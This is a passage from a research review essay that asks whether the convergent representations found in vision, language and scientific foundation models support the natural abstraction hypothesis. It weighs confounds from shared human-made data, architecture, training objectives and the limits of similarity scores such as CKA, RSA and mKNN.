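What can a defender of convergence say? Part of a reply was already in the 2024 paper. Huh and colleagues wrote that two models can't reach the same representation if their inputs contain different information, and that a caption usually leaves out much of what is in a picture. In that case, agreement should rise only up to a cap set by the shared information. They found that longer captions did improve the match. (Phillip Isola, one of the authors, also discussed the disagreement with Koepke and colleagues, who thank him for it.)

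Koepke and colleagues tested this reply too. They had an AI model write descriptions of various lengths for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into a thousand classes. Longer descriptions increased the similarity between vision and language models, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, with similarity still well below that between vision models. It reached 83–92% of that level by CKA, but only 51–58% by a stricter score that compares the full ranking of distances. Missing information therefore explains some of the gap. A defender could still answer that even 500 words leave out most of what distinguishes two photographs of the same breed of dog, and it's hard to see how longer captions alone would settle that. Koepke and colleagues suggest trying to reconstruct pictures from text as a more direct test.

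Their results also don't show agreement falling steadily as the comparison gets finer. The ranking of distances within a single class reached 77–85% of the level among vision models, closer to that level than the ranking across the whole collection. "Coarse but not fine" fairly summarizes the experiments with growing collections, but it is probably too simple a description of everything the models share.

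In a further experiment, the mKNN score fell when each picture had many captions, or each caption many pictures, even though the researchers gave credit for any caption of the right picture. The closest item to a picture may be another picture of the same thing, while the closest item to its caption belongs to something else. Koepke and colleagues treat the drop as a limitation of the score rather than evidence about the models, which seems right.

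### Looking alike for different reasons

Even a high similarity score on a large dataset could be misleading, because correlations in the data can make two networks look alike even when they respond to different features.

Suppose one network sorts pictures by outline and another by surface texture. In ordinary photographs, animal-shaped things are usually furry and vehicle-shaped things are usually smooth, so both networks will put dogs near cats and far from trucks, and their similarity score will be high. A picture of a metal dog would reveal the difference, but the test images may not include one.

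Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, constructed a case in which the difference is certain. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, is a method from neuroscience that lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each system and correlates the two lists. (The stricter score in the ImageNet experiment was a version of it.) They described each object by two numbers, so that it is a point on a plane, and defined two systems by formula. The first compares objects by the distance between their points:

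κ₁(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² ),

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The second compares them by the angle between the lines that run to them from the origin:

κ₂(x, y) = x · y / ( ‖x‖ ‖y‖ ).

The first calculation amounts to placing the objects in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and the second to placing them on a circle.

For a collection of birds and bicycles, the points were arranged so that those far apart in distance were also far apart in angle, and the two systems produced highly correlated results. The correlation was low for a collection of dogs and airplanes, where distance and angle no longer went together, even though neither system had changed. For example, two clusters that lie in the same direction from the origin, one much farther out, are far apart in distance but nearly identical in angle. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading similarity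 a mimic effect, and the dependence of the score on the chosen inputs a modulation effect.

The example of four categories on a plane shows only that this can happen. The same paper then examines recordings from human and monkey brains, and argues that the problem is likely in practice because the collections that researchers use have a hierarchical structure (animals divide into mammals and birds, for example) that very different systems can reflect. This would help explain a puzzle raised in *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*. Researchers often describe networks with high RSA scores as good models of biological vision, yet these networks fail to account for the results of most psychological experiments on vision.

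Shuffling doesn't help here because it gives the score that two unrelated systems would get, and the outline network and the texture network are related through the photographs. Their calibrated score would be well above zero. A larger collection helps only if it includes photographs in which the texture is not the one that usually goes with the outline. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data it is given, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all of the measured agreement.

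Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem. If something in an animal's brain becomes active for horses, and also for cows on a dark night, does it represent horses, or horses-or-cows-in-the-dark? *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on covariance, including those behind the 2024 results, can't answer this question, because they measure what varies together, and two different contents can vary together in every example tested.

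Similarity scores also don't show how a network arrives at its output. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that small, unrepresentative groups of units can produce similar results in brains and networks, and that standard scores can't distinguish shared circuits from matching overall outputs.

### Which similarity the hypothesis needs

The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require distances to match across networks. Suppose two networks both encode the rotation speed and temperature of gears, but the scale for temperature is ten times as large in the second. The abstractions are the same, and translating between the networks takes one multiplication. But the distances between gears differ, and the nearest neighbors may too, because two gears with the same speed but different temperatures can be close in the first network and far apart in the second. CKA would also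 fall, since it is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling but not by stretching along a single direction. The loss of the trend in CKA therefore counts against convergence on one complete geometry, but is only weak evidence against a shared list of concepts.

The same reasoning applies to the photographs of cars. One model puts a car next to others in the same pose, and the other puts it next to others of the same make. mKNN would be low whether the models weight the same concepts differently or the vision model has no usable representation of make. In the first case, the hypothesis is true, since pose and make are both human concepts and both models encode them. In the second, the models really do differ, although the captions may have carried information that the vision model never had.

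Agreement on the closest 1% has the opposite weakness, because the hypothesis predicts it but so do many alternatives. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data should lead to agreement on broad categories anyway. A grouping that puts trees with shrubs and hedges also wouldn't be enough to locate the concept of a tree inside an AI system.

For the hypothesis to hold, the systems must represent the same variables, at about the level of detail of ordinary concepts, and a simple translation between them must keep working on new inputs. For example, a researcher could fit a translation from a vision model to a language model using some makes of car, then check whether it identifies makes left out of the fitting, shown in poses and colors that are unusual for them.

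## Shared human-made data as a cause of convergence

If the translation in that test worked for every make of car left out of the fitting, both models would represent makes of car at about the right level of detail. But makes of car are a human invention, and the two models may agree about them because they learned from the same people. Manufacturers style their cars so that buyers can tell them apart, and buyers learn the names and sometimes type them under photographs.

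Two things with a shared cause tend to match even if nothing else connects them. For networks, that cause could be the structure of the world, or it could be people, who had already sorted the world into categories such as dogs, chairs and weddings before any network was trained on pictures of it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests a modest reading of the convergence results, in which models approach a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. For a photograph of a dog on the internet, the generating process includes the dog, the light and the owner's decision to take the photograph.

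### How people get into the data

Explicit labels are the most direct way for shared human-made data to cause convergence. A network that learns to classify ImageNet photographs has to separate huskies from malamutes because the people who built the dataset put the two breeds in separate classes. Any other network trained on the same labels has to learn the same distinction, so the two networks will agree about huskies whether or not that distinction matters for anything else.

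Captions and running text can also introduce human categories, though less obviously. A reader who commented on Wentworth's 2021 announcement pointed out that a system that has to predict English captions for pictures has an incentive to learn the categories of English. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. If half the blue things in a Russian dataset get each word, a network that ignores the difference loses one bit of predictive accuracy every time it has to predict one of those words. With English captions that just say "blue", it loses nothing. The commenter thought this was good for alignment, since it gives engineers a way to get human concepts into a machine. But it confounds the test, because the captions would produce agreement even if the concepts were peculiar to English speakers.

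Some evidence suggests that captions have this effect. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that models trained on images with text had the most similar representations of any group, whatever their architecture or particular training data.

Image datasets without text still reflect human choices, because people choose what to photograph and how to frame it. The vision model DINOv3 learns without labels or captions, but its training images came from a pool of about 17 billion, made up of public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. Content moderation had already removed some pictures, and the developers then selected 1.7 billion of the rest. In 2022, *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* raised the possibility that ImageNet's close, centered views of objects are critical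 for learning object-related features. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) found that their ImageNet-trained network developed very few units that respond to bodies, although the human brain has extensive areas devoted to them. This is possibly because ImageNet has too little variety of pose and social interaction.

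Networks also learn from other networks, as in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". In *The Platonic Universe* (2025), Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues compared eleven families of models on pictures of galaxies and found that agreement rose with model size in 51 of 69 comparisons. In the DINOv3 family, whose smaller members are students of the largest, it rose in only 9 of 27. Larger students were generally closer to their teacher and further from the other families than smaller students were, even though they encoded the galaxies' physical properties at least as well. Borrell and colleagues caution that the DINOv3 models differ from the others in more than distillation. But if the pattern holds, a teacher and its students should count as roughly one model when tallying how many models agree.

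### Changing the data and keeping the rest

Comparing models that share no training data would address this confound, but it is practically impossible for large models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that the language models it calls independently trained (Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo) all draw on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia. Its best defense is that vision and language models also agree, even though their data hardly overlap directly. This rules out two models memorizing the same files but not a common human source, since the same people photograph weddings and write about them.

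Researchers can still change the data and hold the other factors fixed. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did this within a survey of 162 vision models. They showed each model 22,248 photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object, and made a table S of how similar the model's representations were for every pair. They then approximated each table with 50 non-negative dimensions,

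S ≈ W Wᵀ,

where row i of W says how strongly image i belongs to each dimension. One dimension might have high values for animals, another for red things. To find out how widely models share a dimension w, they matched it with one dimension w′ in each other model and averaged the agreement:

universality(w) = average over the other 161 models of cos²(w, w′).

After correction by shuffling, a score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means that every model has the same dimension. The scores ran from nearly 0 to 0.54, though even repeated decompositions of a single model typically reached only 0.84. Human raters found 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped images at least partly by kind of object or concept. So vision models agree most on the sort of category that people use.

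The study then compared models that differed mainly in their data, or in whether they used the captions.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with 1,000 classes, or its larger version with about 21,000 | Architecture family | No detectable difference (12 models) |
| Which of seven web collections of captioned pictures | Architecture and objective | Seven models scored unusually alike |
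| Learning from captions, from images only, or from both | The same captioned photographs | Caption-trained models scored lowest, but not significantly (9 models) |
| Faces only, or varied objects | Everything except the data | 0.056 for faces, 0.102 to 0.106 for varied objects |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that training data does not explain which dimensions become universal. Their results are fair evidence of this for labels and captions. A list of classes twenty times as long made no difference, which suggests that the particular list was not responsible. Models that did not use captions scored no lower, which suggests that captions were not responsible either. This doesn't contradict the 2024 finding about image-text models, since captions could make the models trained on them more similar to each other without making them more similar to other models.

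The evidence about selection is much weaker. All seven web collections consist of pictures that people took, posted and captioned, so the comparison shows that it hardly matters which collection a model is trained on, but it can't show what would happen without any of them. The score also measures how common a dimension is within this pool of models, most of which learned from everyday photographs. The network trained only on faces, the one real exception to the everyday mix, had about half the universality of related networks. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that both their models and their test images are skewed toward what people find useful.

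Earlier work had put more weight on data. Mahner and colleagues cite studies finding that data and objective often matter more than architecture for resembling brains and behavior, including the 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues that supplied most of the 162 models. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, also from 2024, crossed two architectures with four image collections. The networks trained on ImageNet's million pictures predicted the activity of neurons better than those trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. However, the training targets probably differed too, since one collection consists of images labeled by class and another of image-text pairs.

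Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of selection in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained the same DINOv3 network from scratch three times, each time on 10 million images without labels or captions. One network received everyday photographs, another satellite images, and the third microscope images of cells. The researchers then looked for a linear map from each network's activity to the brain activity of people viewing ordinary scenes and objects.

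Training improved all three networks' match to the human brain, so even a network trained on pictures of cells learns something that the brain also uses. The network trained on everyday photographs clearly matched best, both in the first visual area of the cortex and in a prefrontal region. Raugel and colleagues suggest that simple visual statistics common to all three kinds of image are enough for early visual representations to start forming, but that the rest depends on training with images of what people see.

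This is good evidence that the choice of subject matter shapes representations on its own. It probably overstates the effect, because the test pictures resembled the training data of only one of the three networks. Comparing the three networks with each other, on images unlike anything in their training, would be more informative about the natural abstraction hypothesis.

The evidence that shared data causes convergence in language models is mostly indirect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds its results more consistent with shared training-data statistics than with an architecture-independent abstraction, but leaves the question open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) more firmly attributes whatever similarity remains after training to shared architecture and data. Neither interpretation comes from an experiment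 that trained otherwise identical models on different text.

### Molecules and galaxies

Models of matter should be freer of everyday human concepts than models trained on people's photographs. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Some read molecules as text in SMILES notation, which writes ethanol as CCO. Others take the positions of atoms in space and predict energies and forces. There were also protein models and a few general language models. The team sampled 50,000 structures from each of several databases and compared the models' last hidden layers, mainly with a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbors in both models.

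Models that read strings and models that read coordinates agreed better than any vision-language pair did in the 2024 study by Huh and colleagues. Models of protein sequences and models of folded proteins agreed almost twice as well as the best string-coordinate pairs for small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones also had representations closer to those of the most accurate one. Describing a model's representations took about 5 variables for a database of small molecules and 8 to 10 for three more varied databases, with little difference between architectures. This is roughly what one would expect from Wentworth's first claim, that physical systems have small summaries.

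Part of the agreement arose because the small molecules were all near their lowest-energy shapes, so the string already contained most of the information in the coordinates. The hypothesis predicts agreement most clearly in cases like this, where two descriptions of the same object carry the same information.

Training data still strongly affected the models' representations. On materials like those in the training sets, models trained on the same database resembled each other more than models with the same architecture trained on different databases, and weak models each had a different representation. Most of the models that read coordinates had not trained on OMol25, a database of larger, more complex molecules. On those molecules, models grouped by architecture instead, and almost all of them performed poorly while encoding nearly the same information, because they were all missing the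 same things. Edamadaka and colleagues see convergence among the better models, but conclude that today's models are limited by their data and don't yet encode universal structure.

This result could help reconcile some conflicting reports, since *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found that architecture was the main predictor of similarity among vision models, including on unfamiliar images.

Such data still reflect human choices. The models don't have to discover atoms or chemical elements, because the input format supplies them. A SMILES string also builds in the chemist's idea of a bond. Databases contain the structures that someone thought worth simulating, and many of the models share databases.

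The energies also come from approximate quantum-mechanical calculations rather than measurements. According to the study's list, all but three of the models trained on such energies used variants of a single approximation, PBE. If PBE gets some class of materials wrong, training pushes all the models that learned from it toward the same error. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that learned representations share a structure from the claim that this structure is accurate about the world.

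The MACE-OFF family of models predicted small molecules well but resembled the other strong models only weakly. Edamadaka and colleagues think it is stuck in a local optimum, and note that one of the other strong models does much better on a broader test. But MACE-OFF was also trained on a different database, of molecules instead of materials, with energies computed using a different approximation. The local optimum, the database, or the approximation could explain the weak resemblance.

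Galaxy data avoid some of these problems because the galaxies aren't simulated and telescopes record many of them without anyone choosing each one. Borrell and colleagues used images from three surveys, along with spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. For 45,000 galaxies they also had estimates of distance (as redshift), stellar mass and rate of star formation per unit of mass, which gave them a check from outside the networks. They also corrected their similarity scores by shuffling.

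Larger models encoded these properties better, although all but two of the eleven families had learned mainly from everyday images, video or text. Models that encoded them better also agreed more about which galaxies are neighbors, with correlations of about 0.7 within families and 0.45 across architectures. Agreement measured by CKA showed no such trend. When the researchers removed the directions that encode distance, mass and star formation from 21 pairs of models, agreement fell in every pair, while removing random directions did not lower it. This suggests that the models agreed partly because they encoded the same physical quantities, which is closer to the evidence needed to support the hypothesis than a similarity score alone.

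But nearly all the image models had learned from photographs taken by people, so their agreement about galaxies could come from that training. The comparison with spectra is more independent because, as Borrell and colleagues stress, the image models and the spectrum model had never received each other's type of data. Better image models still matched the spectrum model more closely, a statistically significant trend (p = 0.009) that held after correcting for model size. I'd give this result more weight than any single comparison of models trained on web data, though it involves only one spectrum model.

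Selection affects even these data. In all the models, the direction for greater distance pointed partly the same way as the direction for greater mass. Telescopes can't detect faint galaxies from far away, so the distant galaxies in a survey tend to be bright, and therefore massive. The models thus share a regularity that comes from the sensitivity of telescopes, not from any effect of distance on mass. People introduce a similar bias when they photograph only what interests them, but astronomers can calculate the bias in their surveys.

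In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the representations of 22 models into one, which beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxy properties and shapes. They interpret each model as a noisy view of a common structure, so combining the models averages out the noise. The result could also be explained by different models having learned different facts about galaxies. In either case, the models haven't fully converged, since combining 22 identical representations would be no better than using one.

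### One observation, copied many times

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that human categories came from people's experience of the world. If the hypothesis is true, people found the world's natural abstractions and wrote them down, and networks would then learn those abstractions from human data. Koepke and colleagues mention a stronger version of this idea, that language already contains whatever part of the world is relevant to people.

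Two findings give this reply some support. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* reports brain scans in which babies' responses distinguished categories of pictures long before the babies knew any words for them. In the survey by Mahner and colleagues, models with more universal dimensions also better predicted brain activity in two macaques (a correlation of 0.74), which had not learned English nouns. So people probably didn't invent all of these categories through language. But babies and macaques share much of our evolutionary history, and people chose the test pictures.

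When researchers trained nine models further to match human judgments of similarity, eight of them became more universal. Defenders and skeptics of the natural abstraction hypothesis would both predict this result, defenders because the human judgments would move the models toward the structure of the world, and skeptics because the judgments would move them toward what the other models had already absorbed from people.

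The trouble is that even if the reply is right, it doesn't make the agreement of networks into evidence. Let N be the claim that some concept is natural, Z the fact that people have the concept, and M₁, …, Mₙ the facts that n models have it. If the models got the concept only through human data, then

P(N given Z, M₁, …, Mₙ) = P(N given Z).

Once we know that people have a concept, finding it in models that copied it from human data adds no evidence that the concept is natural. To take invented numbers, suppose people would have the concept of a tree with a probability of 0.9 if it is natural and 0.3 if it isn't. If we start from even odds, learning that people have the concept raises the probability that it is natural to 0.75. The probability stays at 0.75 however many networks learn the concept from what people wrote. If two other learners with the same probabilities, and no contact with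 human data, also arrived at the concept, the probability would rise to 0.96.

Real networks fall between these extremes. Photographs contain a lot that no caption mentions, and a network trained without labels may find a category in the pixels alone. A result should count as weaker evidence for the hypothesis when more of the concept could have come through people. That share is hard to measure for web data and easier to measure for spectra.

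It's also unclear how many independent observations human data provide. The commenter who raised the point about captions doubted the strong form of the hypothesis because people have nearly identical brains, yet their abstractions differ across languages, cultures and even academic fields. Another commenter described traditional Pacific navigators, who track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, although the navigators sometimes invented it. The navigators found Western charts just as baffling. Both systems get boats to their destinations, which suggests that human data can show that an abstraction is useful without showing that it is the only natural one.

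Wentworth accepts that some categories are natural only because people use them, as discussed earlier for the concept of a parent. A tree's DNA is a parallel case that involves no minds. If a single tree were all that remained of the Earth, most of its DNA sequence would predict nothing far away. With millions of related trees, the same sequence predicts a great deal and becomes a natural abstraction.

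Land ownership also depends on human convention. American law once gave a landowner control of the space above the land to an indefinite height, but this changed because of airplanes. Anyone predicting what courts, builders or airlines will do needs the current version of the concept. A learner that had only ever received images of forests from orbit might well arrive at something like "tree". Failing to do so would count against the hypothesis, but failing to arrive at "landowner" would not.

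## Shared architectures and training objectives as causes of convergence

Two networks with no training data in common could still learn similar representations because they share an architecture or a training objective. A network's architecture specifies which units connect to which and what kind of calculation each layer performs. Its training objective is the quantity that training improves, such as the probability the network gives to the next word of a text.

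### What an architecture makes cheap

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, process a picture with small filters. A filter that covers 7 by 7 pixels of a gray picture has 49 weights, and the network applies the same 49 weights at every position, so one filter can detect a vertical edge anywhere. Without this sharing, a unit that covers a whole picture of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 weights, and detecting the same edge one pixel further left takes another unit with its own weights. Comparing distant parts of a picture is much harder for a convolutional network. With 3-by-3 filters, each layer widens the patch that affects a unit by two pixels, so it takes 112 layers before one unit can depend on the whole picture. (Real networks need fewer because they shrink the picture along the way.)

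Practically every convolutional network trained on photographs develops edge detectors in its early layers. Photographs contain a lot of edges, but a filter with 49 weights also can't detect much besides edges, stripes and blobs.

Most language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. At each word, the network computes a list of numbers and compares it with another list computed at every earlier word. It turns the matches into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the information stored at those words. This makes copying easy. If a text has mentioned "Dr. Okonkwo" and another "Dr." appears, two layers of attention are enough to find the earlier "Dr." and fetch the word that followed it, even from thousands of words back. An older design, the recurrent network, reads one word at a time and keeps everything in a fixed-size memory, so it must already have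 stored the name. When two transformers both contain copying circuits, it is partly because texts repeat names and partly because attention makes copying easy.

### Untrained networks that already agree

Architecture can produce high similarity scores before any training. A wide layer with random weights scrambles its input but roughly preserves which inputs are alike, because it maps nearly identical inputs to nearly identical outputs. Two untrained networks given the same inputs therefore both preserve much of the similarity structure among those inputs.

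In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang compared 14 language models from eight families, using 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models' average CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. The overlap between lists of five nearest neighbors was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity of the untrained models to three shared components: causal masking (each word can draw only on earlier words), residual streams (each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it) and layer normalization (the network rescales its numbers as it goes). They conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining agreement comes from shared architecture and data.

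The CKA values are uncalibrated, and 800 questions are few for networks that are typically thousands of units wide. But the neighbor overlap, which would be about 0.006 by chance, supports the same order, so this surprising order is probably real.

Two untrained networks agree because neither has transformed its input much, but two trained networks might agree about something else entirely, such as which questions are about chemistry. Training could therefore have replaced all of the original agreement with a smaller amount of a more interesting kind, so the fall from 0.864 to 0.612 doesn't show that the remaining agreement is a residue of the original.

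One way to measure the architecture's contribution is to compare trained networks with untrained ones. For convolutional networks, *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) cites earlier work in which the first layer of a trained ten-layer network had a CKA slightly above 0.8 with the same layer of an untrained network, and it reports values near 1 in some of its own experiments. It also cites a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen in which trained networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled networks trained on a different task. At least in early layers, much of the representation due to the architecture can remain after training.

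Usama and Chang split each language model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Before that layer, trained models had an average CKA of 0.875, about the same as untrained ones. After it, the trained models' average was 0.274. Much of the gap between trained and untrained models may therefore come from late layers, where only trained models prepare an answer.

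The trained models also agreed more on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). The proposed explanation is that on hard questions attention spreads thinly over all the words. An even average of the words is similar in any transformer, so the agreement would come from the default behavior of the models' shared architecture. The evidence for this is correlational, and the pattern reversed for mathematics, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. If so, success leads to convergence in mathematics, as proponents of the natural abstraction hypothesis would expect.

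### When the mathematics guarantees agreement

Training objectives can force agreement more directly. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that compute the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ_y′ exp( f(x) · g(y′) ).

Here f(x) is the last-layer representation of the input x, and g(y) is the representation the model has learned for each possible output y. Both are lists of M numbers. This family includes the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, ordinary image classifiers, and some networks that learn from images without labels.

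The theorem covers two models of this kind with the same M and the same possible outputs. It has two conditions:

- Both models give exactly the same probability to every output for every input.
- The outputs are diverse enough, meaning that there are M pairs of outputs (a, b) for which the differences g(a) − g(b) point in M independent directions, in both models.

Then there is a single invertible matrix Q such that f′(x) = Q f(x) for every input x, so the two representations are the same up to a linear map. This result is known as linear identifiability, because statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data fixes it.

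The proof is short. Divide the probability of output a by the probability of output b. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

log [ p(a | x) / p(b | x) ] = ( g(a) − g(b) ) · f(x).

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Each such equation works like a measurement of f(x) along one direction, and M measurements in independent directions fix a point in M-dimensional space. If the columns of L and L′ hold the M differences for the two models, then

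L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), and so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x).

The matrix in front of f(x) is Q, and it doesn't depend on x.

The diversity condition requires at least M + 1 outputs, where M is the number of units in the model's last layer. The smallest version of GPT-2 meets it, with about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and 768 units in the last layer. An image classifier with 1,000 classes and 2,048 units in the last layer has too few outputs.

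The argument holds for any probabilities, including ones unrelated to the world. In a simulation, Roeder and colleagues scattered points on a plane and divided them into 18 arbitrary classes by their direction from the center. They trained two networks from different random starting weights, and after about 4,000 steps a linear map nearly aligned the two representations. So if two models in this family have learned to make the same predictions, agreement between their last layers is no evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because that agreement is certain whether or not the hypothesis is true. The usual explanation for the matching predictions is that the models learned from the same kind of data.

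The guarantee covers only the last layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more closely related across models than any of the three earlier layers they tested.

A linear match also can't test discreteness. Suppose one network encodes log ω and log T, the logarithms of a gear's rotation speed and temperature, and another encodes α log ω + β log T for two different choices of α and β. The second network's values are the logarithms of the blends ω^α · T^β that discreteness rules out. A linear map turns either network's representation into the other's, so the two are equivalent under the theorem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the broader point that identifiability concerns the structure one can stably recover and doesn't settle what exists in the world.

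In practice, a linear match may be even weaker evidence of convergence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that on a finite sample, agreement up to a sufficiently permissive linear map can become nearly trivial. If a network has more than 1,000 units, a linear map can usually send its representations of 1,000 inputs exactly to any other set of 1,000 points. The map therefore has to be tested on new inputs here too.

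### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Real networks never have exactly equal outputs, so it matters whether the theorem still holds approximately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that it need not. They measured the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over inputs of

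Σ_y p(y | x) · log [ p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ].

For models in this family, the usual training objective amounts to reducing the KL divergence from the data.

The proof's weak point is that it recovers f(x) from the ratios between probabilities, including tiny probabilities that hardly affect the KL divergence. Suppose that for a photograph of a truck, one model assigns probabilities of 0.9999 to "truck", 0.00009 to "automobile" and 0.00001 to "horse", while another model swaps the last two. The models place the truck on opposite sides of the boundary between automobile and horse, but the KL divergence between them is only about 0.0002.

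Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models on this principle. They placed the inputs for each output in a cluster, rearranged the clusters in the second model, and then lengthened the g(y) vectors, which makes both models more confident. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Their linear similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match, stayed at about 0.001.

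They also found rearranged clusters in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had almost identical test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This example is less extreme than the constructed ones, and because the two networks' outputs were not close (KL divergence of about 1.1), it shows only that equally good networks can differ. The researchers had also restricted the last layer to two numbers, which leaves little room for each cluster to lie near everything it resembles. Even so, trucks and automobiles were neighbors in every retraining.

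A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure of closeness that does guarantee similar representations. It compares the models' raw scores f(x) · g(y), called logits, so improbable outputs count as much as probable ones. A small KL divergence also limits this distance, but very loosely. If neither model gives any output a probability below τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible outputs, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. In distillation experiments, students that matched their teacher's probabilities could lose concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher, while students that matched its logits preserved them better. Even training a model to copy another's predictions may therefore fail to copy its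 representation.

These results weaken identifiability as a confound. When the last layers of real networks agree, the theorem can't fully explain the agreement, because the networks could have made nearly the same predictions with quite different representations. Something else must have favored similar representations, and network size may be part of it. In the 2025 study, 20 networks at each of several widths learned to classify points on a plane, and the wider networks had more similar outputs and representations. The classes were again arbitrary slices of a circle, so the convergence must have come from the learners and their shared task.

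Some training objectives don't force networks to learn the same representation, even in ideal conditions. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network learns to predict its representation of one view of a scene from its representation of another. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) analyzes an idealized version in which every view determines the complete state of the scene. Any function of the state is then optimal, once rescaled so that its components are uncorrelated and equally variable, because it takes the same value for both views. One network could encode the objects' positions and another their colors, and both would be optimal. Because the objective leaves networks free to differ, agreement between them would be more informative than agreement that an objective forces.

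The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons of vision models with language models, because the two have different outputs. The agreement that Huh and colleagues found between them in 2024 therefore needs another explanation.

### Objective against architecture in vision models

Vision models allow a more direct comparison of the two causes, because engineers train similar architectures with very different objectives. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Laure Ciernik, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, which ranged from everyday objects to flowers, aircraft and medical scans. They sorted the models by objective, architecture, size and training data. The three types of objective were predicting labels (supervised), matching pictures with captions (image-text), and learning from pictures alone (self-supervised).

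For each dataset, they computed the CKA of all 2,016 pairs of models, then correlated these scores between every two datasets. A high correlation means that pairs of models that are relatively similar on flowers are also relatively similar on medical scans, even if all the scores are lower there. This consistency differs from similarity itself. If three models scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 with each other on one dataset and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on another, the correlation would be 1.

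Over all pairs of datasets, the average correlation was 0.756. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between supervised and image-text models. Whether a model was a convolutional network or a transformer made no significant difference, although pairs that mixed the two were slightly less consistent. Size had a modest effect. When the researchers plotted the models so that similar ones lay close together, all the image-text models and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate clusters, but the models didn't obviously group by architecture or size.

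Ciernik and colleagues suspect that training on labels and captions ties a model's features to particular categories, and that these features then transfer poorly to pictures without those categories. Self-supervised models have no such categories to fit. Two less interesting explanations in the paper are that the representations researchers usually extract from self-supervised models may lie further from the final output, and that self-supervised objectives vary widely.

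The training objective was also confounded with the training data, as the paper acknowledges. Only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on the larger version of ImageNet was supervised. An apparent effect of the objective could therefore be partly an effect of the data.

The same study complicates the idea that better models have more similar representations. On datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, two accurate models always had fairly similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models did not. Ciernik and colleagues think this is because varied images can be classified correctly in more than one way. For example, a network can often recognize a boat from the water around it. Accuracy seems to lead to convergence mainly when there are few ways to do a task well.

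Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, removed the confound with data by choosing 35 vision models that had all trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. They sorted the models into families by architecture and training method, then asked which similarity scores could recover the families. Their main measure was

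d′ = ( μ_within − μ_between ) / √( ½ (σ²_within + σ²_between) ),

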